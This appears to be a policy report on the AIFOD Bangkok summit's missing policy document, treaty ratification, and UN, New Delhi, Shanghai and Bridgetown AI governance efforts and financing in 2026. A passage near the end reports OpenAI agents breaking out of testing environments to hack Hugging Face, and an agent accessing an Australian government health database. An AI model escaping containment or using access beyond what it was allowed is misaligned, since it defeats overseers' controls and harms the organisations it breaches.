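AIFOD does not appear to have published the policy document expected from Bangkok. No known source gives its title, final contents or signatories. Governments could not have ratified it, because ratification applies only to treaties.

India Today NE reported that the document was expected to go before "member nations for ratification" and to influence future international frameworks on AI. The story ran the day after the summit closed but still described the document in the future tense, so delegates probably left without a finished text.

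AIFOD may have dropped the plan, sent a text only to delegates or posted one on its website without publicity. Its 2024 declaration was online within two weeks of the meeting, and SWISDATA, a participating organisation, shared the link in *Finally we have an Outcome Declaration* (2024). The long silence after Bangkok therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the document was never finished.

Several unrelated texts have similar names. Digital ministers from South-East Asia endorsed ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) a year before the summit. Scholars and policymakers wrote the Asian Bioethics Conference's *Bangkok Declaration on the Social, Legal and Ethical Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2026, Asia-Pacific governments adopted a Baku-Bangkok Declaration on social development at a session of ESCAP, the UN commission whose hall AIFOD had used, The Nation reported.

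### Why governments could not ratify it

A state ratifies a treaty when it formally agrees to be bound by it. Governments first negotiate the final text. Their representatives then sign it, which usually signals support but does not yet bind the state. Each government then gets whatever approval its constitution requires, often from parliament, and deposits a document confirming its consent. The treaty takes effect once enough states have done this.

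The UN Convention against Cybercrime is partway through this process. Countries began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and it will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth state formally joins, according to a joint statement issued in Bangkok by the Global Partnership against Online Scams. A country that signed in Hanoi but never ratifies will not be bound by it.

No report suggests that governments negotiated a treaty at the AIFOD summit. The forum's members are individuals, so it has no "member nations" to consult. The phrase may refer to members of the UN, but they have no procedure for ratifying an outside group's recommendations. Haobam Joyremba, the businessman who "represented" India, could help write a document but not commit India to it.

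E.P. Chet Greene, by contrast, could have signed a treaty for Antigua and Barbuda, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a foreign minister can sign without special written authority. But that would have required a treaty to sign and at least one other state willing to join it.

The newspaper may have meant only "approval". Even texts that governments do approve seldom bind them on AI. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* lists 103 documents on AI governance, of which only six create legal obligations: five laws and one treaty, a Council of Europe convention. Over 90 countries and international organisations supported the declaration from the New Delhi summit, held two weeks after Bangkok, but it was voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

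### How the text could still reach governments

The most direct route would be through a UN member state. Antigua and Barbuda, AIFOD's partner, could ask the UN to circulate the document as an annex to a letter, or put some of its wording into a draft General Assembly resolution. Other countries could then amend the draft, vote it down or ignore it. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, described the UN as "the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Even if the resolution passed, it would be only a recommendation.

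Outside groups have occasionally achieved much more this way. Six NGOs began a campaign against landmines in 1992, and five years later governments agreed to a treaty banning them. The campaigners had one specific demand and governments willing to lead the negotiations. A broad document about inclusion and sovereignty would be harder to turn into obligations.

An NGO with consultative status, which CIRID probably has and AIFOD apparently lacks, could also submit the text as a written statement. The UN would give the statement a document number and circulate it to delegates as the NGO's own view, but no government would have to agree with it or reply.

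UN consultations are open to a wider range of groups. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Under the plan for its July 2026 meeting, each thematic discussion would have one government co-chair and one outside co-chair, and outside groups could speak if they signed up beforehand. Points from these discussions could go into the co-chairs' summary, according to a United Nations transcript page.

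Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used the opportunity to call for an AI agenda led by the Global South in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). AIFOD had five months between the Bangkok summit and the meeting to prepare a similar submission, but there is no sign that it made one. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) recommends linking AI summits to UN discussions in this way, using the New Delhi summit as its example.

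A government could also copy useful wording into its own policy without asking anyone. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a private conference the year before. This may be the easiest option for a short AIFOD text, since one interested official could start the process. It would work best if the text had ready-to-use wording, such as a contract clause requiring a supplier to hand over a ministry's data within 30 days.

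### What the forum's other texts say

AIFOD's other summits also produced texts, or planned to. The table leaves out the 2023 lawyers' declaration, which predates the forum's work on development.

| Summit | Text | Known from | Who reportedly backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, July 2024 | Vienna Forum Outcome Declaration | The full text | "The participants", without names |
| Geneva, January 2025 | Geneva Winter Summit Declaration | A participant's summary | Not stated |
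| Vienna, July 2025 | Vienna Conference Consensus | A press report | Representatives from over 80 countries |
| Vienna, July 2025 | FAIR Framework | A participant's summary | Not stated |
| Bangkok, February 2026 | Consolidated policy document | Reports of a plan | Nobody known |
| Geneva, August 2026 | Geneva Compact on AI Sovereignty, or Geneva Recommendations | Notices before the event | Nobody known |

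AIFOD's *AI For Developing Countries Vienna Forum Outcome Declaration* (2024) has eleven points. It calls for a greater say for developing countries in AI governance, supports data sovereignty and argues that access to AI can't be fair unless prices are affordable. It also says that technology companies "commit" to providing tools for peacebuilding, but it names no company, tool or deadline.

In one sentence, the document accepts AI as a tool but rejects its use "for making decisions", which goes much further than the rest of the text. Taken literally, this would stop a bank from using AI to block a suspicious card payment automatically. A ministry would have to narrow the rule, perhaps to decisions about prison sentences and welfare claims, before putting it into law.

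The declaration also draws on UN texts, but carelessly. It cites the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI by the number of a UN press release. It "reaffirms" the principles of the Global Digital Compact, which governments did not adopt until two months later. These are small mistakes, but a diplomat would have to correct them before showing the text to other governments.

The eleventh point sets up a committee to write action plans, monitor progress and report regularly. It was probably a late addition, because AIFOD's account of the closing day, *AI for Developing Countries Forum Concludes with Groundbreaking Decleration and Rich Discussions*, lists only the other ten points. The forum's press release about its next Vienna summit, a year later, does not mention the committee, and there is no known report by it.

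The Geneva declaration of January 2025 seems to have added little. The Human Colossus Foundation, which took part, summarised the declaration as a call for fair access to AI, a balance between regulation and innovation, and closer international cooperation on ethics, all of which were already in the 2024 text.

The Vienna Conference Consensus of July 2025 sounds more practical. According to MENews247, it gives guidance on setting up investment partnerships, judging AI by its long-term effects and aligning private money with public goals. It also encourages neighbouring countries to pool technical staff and policy work. The summit presented ways to measure "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait for a return. An investor in a rural telemedicine service, for example, might accept repayment over 15 years and count the number of patients treated as part of the return.

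MENews247 probably overstated the consensus by calling it an "international agreement". Officials attended, including Idibek Kalandar, Tajikistan's ambassador to the UN in Vienna; Brian Poe Llamanzares, a Philippine congressman; and Andrea Jacobs of Antigua and Barbuda's legal affairs ministry. The coverage lists them as speakers but does not report whether they signed anything, and even an ambassador normally needs written authority to sign a treaty.

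As in Bangkok, the "representatives" could also include people who came on their own behalf. The summit's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy claims "breakthrough frameworks" and a global coalition but mentions neither a signed consensus nor 80 countries. If 80 governments had signed an agreement, the organisers would almost certainly have announced it there.

SWISDATA's *AIFOD Vienna Summit 2025* (2025) describes a different closing text, the FAIR Framework, short for "Future AI Investment Responsibility". Its principles include Ubuntu (an African philosophy that emphasises people's dependence on one another), respect for traditional knowledge and a leading role for small countries. MENews247 refers instead to "FAIR Standards" for ethical use and data governance. These may be two names for the same work, but the accounts differ on what it covers.

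SWISDATA also wrote that countries around the world were already applying the FAIR principles, but it didn't name any. The claim would be hard to check even with a list, because many national AI policies promise to put people first and respect local culture. A government citation of the framework, or an unusual phrase copied from it, would be much better evidence. No government or UN body is known to have cited any of AIFOD's texts or copied such a phrase from them.

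### The August 2026 summit in Geneva

AIFOD planned its next summit, themed "Small Takes the Lead", for 12–14 August 2026 at the UN's Geneva headquarters. The first day was to cover small companies and the second small countries, including what they should own themselves and what they should share with neighbours. The third was to cover small models and small languages, according to Telecom26's *AIFOD Geneva 2026* (2026), a blog post by a connectivity company that planned to attend. This agenda followed closely from the discussions in Bangkok.

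Advance notices differed on what the summit would produce. Time Machine wrote that participants would discuss a "proposed Geneva Compact on AI Sovereignty", while Telecom26 wrote a week before the event that the summit would end by adopting "Geneva Recommendations". The organisers may have planned two documents, or given the compact a more modest name. "Recommendations" would be more accurate for a text written by delegates, since "compact" suggests promises between governments.

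The two notices also differ on expected attendance. Telecom26 expected over 500 leaders from more than 150 countries, three times as many countries as Time Machine did. No known report from after the summit describes the closing session, so it is unclear whether delegates adopted either text or discussed the missing document from Bangkok.

### Contacts, partnerships and projects

A summit can be useful without producing a document. For example, an official might meet an engineer there who later fixes a ministry's records system. Such results often take years and may never appear in the press.

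The participants' accounts contain few concrete results. Kavi Global, which promoted national AI centres at the summit, published its account more than four months later. The account lists five obstacles for developing countries (capital, compute, context, competency and connectivity) and presents the centres as the answer to all of them. It does not name a government that agreed to set one up after the summit. The Bangladeshi university's talks with AIFOD's founders about working together also have no known result.

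The forum has sometimes counted existing work among its achievements. Its 2025 press release lists "successful sandbox models from Nigeria to Papua New Guinea" as an accomplishment of the Vienna summit. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under supervision before they meet every rule. A three-day meeting can't have created successful sandboxes in several countries, though it may have helped other officials learn from them.

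Repeat attendance is better evidence that people find the meetings useful. Joyremba and officials from Antigua and Barbuda have kept coming back, and Thoughtworks sent Sara Michelazzo to Vienna in 2025 and Sebastian Werner to Bangkok in 2026. Companies may return mainly to find customers, but customers can benefit too.

AIFOD also runs a weekly online discussion of AI news. On 3 October 2026, its panel discussed what the chipmaker AMD's planned purchase of World Labs, an AI research company, would mean for developing countries. In *You cannot download a data centre*, one panellist, Sadki (2026), argued that sovereignty is the ability to choose, leave and judge a system.

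Sadki also advised governments to measure the cost per successfully completed task. Suppose one system costs 1 cent per attempt to sort a patient's referral letter and succeeds one time in ten, while another costs 5 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. The first costs 10 cents per correctly sorted letter and the second less than 6, even before counting the pay of staff who find the mistakes.

A health ministry could use this advice without waiting for a declaration. But none of the five panellists was listed as holding a government post, so the advice still had to reach the people who sign the contracts. AIFOD could find out how often such advice reaches them by asking delegates, a year after each summit, to name any contract, pilot project or law that began there.

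## What have governments agreed on AI inclusion and sovereignty since?

Since 2024, governments have agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, to discuss AI governance every year and to encourage investment in poorer countries. They have not made a binding global promise to give any country chips, money or training, and a UN fund for AI capacity was still only a proposal in late November 2026.

Many of their demands matched those made in Bangkok, but these came from presidents, ministers and ambassadors, who can negotiate for their countries.

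### The Global Digital Compact and its two bodies

Most of the UN's current work on AI governance stems from the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The United Nations says the Compact is not legally binding. In it, governments decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and start the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to fund AI capacity in poorer countries.

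Governments settled the details 11 months later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They limited both bodies to non-military AI, so a country worried about autonomous weapons has to raise them elsewhere.

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. Without these limits, a search for leading AI experts could easily have produced a mostly American and Chinese panel. Candidates must also disclose conflicts of interest.

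The Panel publishes an annual summary report and shorter briefs, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that chatbots give worse medical advice in Amharic than in English, but it could not tell Ethiopia to ban them. The resolution gives the Panel no power to inspect a company or demand data.

The General Assembly approved the members on 12 February 2026, six days after the Bangkok summit closed, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to South Centre (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not record a vote. An American delegate said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Inquirer reported. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed over 2,600 candidates.

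The Dialogue, which is also open to outside groups, meets for at most two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not have to negotiate or sign a text. This makes it easier for rivals to attend, but nobody can hold a government to the summary.

Neither body received a new budget. The resolution directs the UN to support them "within existing resources" and invites donors to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. Ministers who can't get a travel grant may be unable to attend.

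The Dialogue may gain some influence in 2027. The co-chairs of its second meeting, in New York on 3–4 May, have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact at the General Assembly session that begins in September, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### New Delhi, February 2026

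The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ended with a declaration that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed. CADE reports that the declaration's seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras", include access to AI resources, training and science.

It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI tools and support local innovation. A "Global AI Impact Commons" would help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere. Guiding principles on reskilling and a handbook on workforce development cover training. All of these are voluntary.

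Critics complained that the declaration was too generic. The criticism was fair on access, at least, because CADE's account includes no amount of computing power, sum of money or deadline. A promise of 100,000 chip-hours a year for universities in every low-income country by 2028, for example, would have been easy to check, but it would have attracted far fewer signatures because someone would have had to pay for it.

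The modest parts of what governments agreed may prove the most useful. A health ministry could save months by copying another country's working system for spotting medicine shortages, and this requires little more than documentation and a few phone calls. Another practical step was a UN-backed network of institutions that train people in AI. Fourteen countries had nominated members, including Ethiopia, Guinea, India, Senegal and Vietnam, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

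### Geneva, July 2026

Over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 91 signatures in New Delhi, so he probably meant a narrower set of meetings.

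Before the meeting, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Ministers from countries with few engineers have to explain at home why nobody can use the most advanced models, so they can't concentrate only on the dangers, as campaigners can.

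UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" found by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and that closing them takes sustained investment. The co-chairs also wrote that countries need capacity and "not access alone", which is close to what speakers in Bangkok had argued. But this was the co-chairs' own reading of the discussion and did not commit any government to invest.

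Their claim of convergence on human rights seems overstated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to them explicitly. The omission matters for sovereignty because a state can use greater control over AI against its own citizens, though leaving rights out of a short statement doesn't mean the group opposes them. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to real commitments.

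The Panel presented its first report at the same meeting. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. According to The Next Web (2026), the Panel also warned that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

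The AI for Good Global Commission, a smaller group that a UN agency launched that month, might give a few developing countries more direct contact with the industry. Its members, about 44 in all, include leaders from Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. A president could use a meeting to ask for cheaper computing, though the companies don't have to agree.

### Shanghai and the American alternative

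Ten days after the Dialogue, China promoted a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish it. China presented it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". Chinese officials also published an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing.

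An agreement that founds an international organisation is normally a treaty, so this one may eventually bind its members, though it could require little more than paying dues and attending meetings. Speakers at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw few clear commitments in the plan and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. The speakers were anonymous and two Western think tanks ran the discussion, but the point about commitments is fair, because the accounts of Shanghai give no sum of money or amount of computing power.

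One participant suggested that China has done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A ministry can download these models without joining anything. Membership would add more if it came with engineers, chips or a guarantee that new models will also be open.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. The State Department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that tracks shipments, beginning with Panama's ports, rather than for building AI in poorer countries. After the US government's order on Fable 5 in June, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

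### The General Assembly, September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Leaders set out positions in these speeches, but their proposals have no legal effect.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye made the most ambitious legal proposal, a UN convention on AI. Negotiations would probably take years, and the countries with the leading AI companies could decline to join. Japan's prime minister pointed instead to the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing set of voluntary principles.

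Others focused on access. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable prices. Jahangir and Hendrix quote both leaders but give no budget for either idea.

Two African governments linked AI to minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mentioned the country's cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more minerals to be processed in Africa. Their position is stronger than an appeal to fairness because mineral exporters have something to trade. They could ask a buyer to include computing time or training places in the deal. But the buyer may find another supplier, and a government that needs the export income can't refuse to sell for long.

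India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulating AI in advance and promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Both positions protect national choice, but they could lead to very different rules. If an agent run from Argentina damaged a hospital's records in Uruguay, limited liability might leave the hospital to pay for most of the damage.

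The Security Council held its own meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI on 23 September. Guterres warned there against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, replied that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Any binding global limit would be weak without the United States, because most leading models are American.

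Smaller groups of governments went further. Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked countries to consider creating a new international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported the call at the start, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November, according to Global Issues.

### Bridgetown, November 2026

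Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the summit, Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). It would also include support to help every country put these into practice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said beforehand that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

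A year is a short time for 193 governments to negotiate even a voluntary text. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, to give every country a basic level of computing power. This was the most concrete idea on compute at any of the year's meetings. The countries in each pool would still have to agree on who hosts the chips, who pays when they wear out and whose jobs run first.

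Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted buyers to have more power. Asked whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it had to be "a condition of the sale". Her proposal would let the customers' own government cut off their access, as a foreign government had done in the June export order.

A kill switch would work best for systems that a country has bought. If a bank's AI assistant began sending money to the wrong accounts, Barbados could shut it down, provided the bank could operate without it. The switch would be much less useful against an AI agent that attacked the bank from a server abroad. Mottley also agreed that the company behind the agent should have to pay in that case. Collecting the money would require a court with authority over the company.

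### Is there any money?

The table compares what the main texts and meetings offered. "None" in the last column means governments took on no legal duty to provide anything.

| Text or meeting | Compute | Money | Training | A say in the rules | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact and its 2025 resolution | A topic for the Dialogue | A request for financing options | A topic for the Dialogue | The Panel and the Dialogue | None |
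| New Delhi declaration | A voluntary charter on access | No sum reported | Voluntary principles and a handbook | General cooperation | None |
| Geneva Dialogue | Calls for investment | No sum reported | Calls for investment | Open to every government | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Part of a Chinese action plan | No sum reported | Help with building domestic AI | Membership | May bind members |
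| Bridgetown summit | Proposed regional pools of chips | A call for investment | Support for safety testing | Talks on a framework | None |

The UN has a detailed plan for a fund. In the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would begin with the lowest tier, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and few people have AI skills. It would pay for a basic level of computing, data, training and adapted models, and for a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

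Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a first group of countries up a tier in two to four years. In New Delhi he set the target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). This is true only of the largest companies.

Nine months later, in Bridgetown, the fund was still described as something he "has proposed". No known report names a donor or a sum paid in. The UN's progress page for the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone on AI financing, the delivery of Guterres's report, which the UN could meet without raising any money and which is marked as completed.

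The fund's $1 billion to $3 billion, divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, would give each about $11 million to $33 million. Over four years, even the lower figure is about $2.7 million a year. At the prices used earlier, ten engineers on Latin American salaries and a server with eight advanced chips would together cost about $510,000 a year. The fund could therefore pay for a small team in each country to adapt open models, with money left for data and training, but not for competing to build leading models.

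Raising the money is the harder part. One option in the report is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the lower rate, raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion in transactions. Each company would also have a reason to leave the donating to its competitors. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need more than seven years to raise $1 billion.

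Another option is to copy the bonds that pay for vaccines. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors provide the cash upfront. This would give poorer countries the binding commitment that the summit declarations lack. This approach suits training and power lines better than chips, since donors would still be paying for the chips long after they were obsolete.

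Some announcements have involved larger sums. For example, a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. Guterres warned in his report that several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the funds announced so far.

### Would slowing AI protect poorer countries or shut them out?

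Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He took calls for a slowdown seriously but feared that a few countries or companies would use it to control access.

That fear is reasonable. If governments limited the training of new models tomorrow, American and Chinese companies would keep the ones they already have, while developers elsewhere would have to stop with less advanced ones. The companies with the most lawyers would also find it easiest to meet new testing rules. The June order had already shown that a government could cut off the rest of the world on security grounds.

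Delaying AI also does harm. In a speech, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia" and listed health, education and farming among the things AI could improve. If a better diagnostic model arrives two years late, a patient who lives a day's journey from the nearest specialist may lose much more than a patient in a city with many specialists. Cheap open models also tend to follow the leading ones, so slower progress on the leading models could eventually affect village clinics.

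The case for safety limits starts from the same inequality. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill said, citing the World Bank, that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A criminal with a powerful model can attack a bank in either group, but a bank in a low-income country may have no response team to call.

Recent incidents show that this risk is real. According to the Center on International Cooperation, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. A poorer country, without the staff Australia has to investigate such a breach, might never notice one.

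Mottley argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a state that can't understand and regulate AI can't protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). On this view, common safety rules give small states protection they couldn't get alone. Barbados can't make a foreign company test its models before release, but a large group of countries might be able to, especially if they made testing a condition of selling in their markets. President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested a similar condition for the Paris Call, another set of AI safety principles.

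Low-income countries would also lose less from a slowdown today than Nigeria suggests. Most of their people are offline, and existing models are good enough for many of the jobs discussed in Bangkok, such as sorting complaints or giving advice on crops. Electricity, internet connections and skilled staff would help them sooner than a more powerful model. Countries such as India would lose more because they have the engineers and customers to use better models quickly.

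The two sides are therefore closer than their speeches suggest, because governments can slow the development of new models without restricting the use of existing ones. A limit on the largest training runs would not stop a ministry from fine-tuning a model it had already downloaded. Governments could also reduce the risk of gatekeeping by publishing the tests, bringing in evaluators from developing countries, and applying the same limits to the leading companies. Guterres's framework covers some of this, but it promises support for safety measures and does not guarantee access to the models.

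Cybersecurity is the hardest case, because companies may have good reason to give models such as Mythos 5 to trusted partners first. But if all those partners are in rich countries, hospitals and banks elsewhere will have to wait, even though attackers may not. One remedy would be to include the response teams of low-income countries among the first users, which would cost very little because there are only six.
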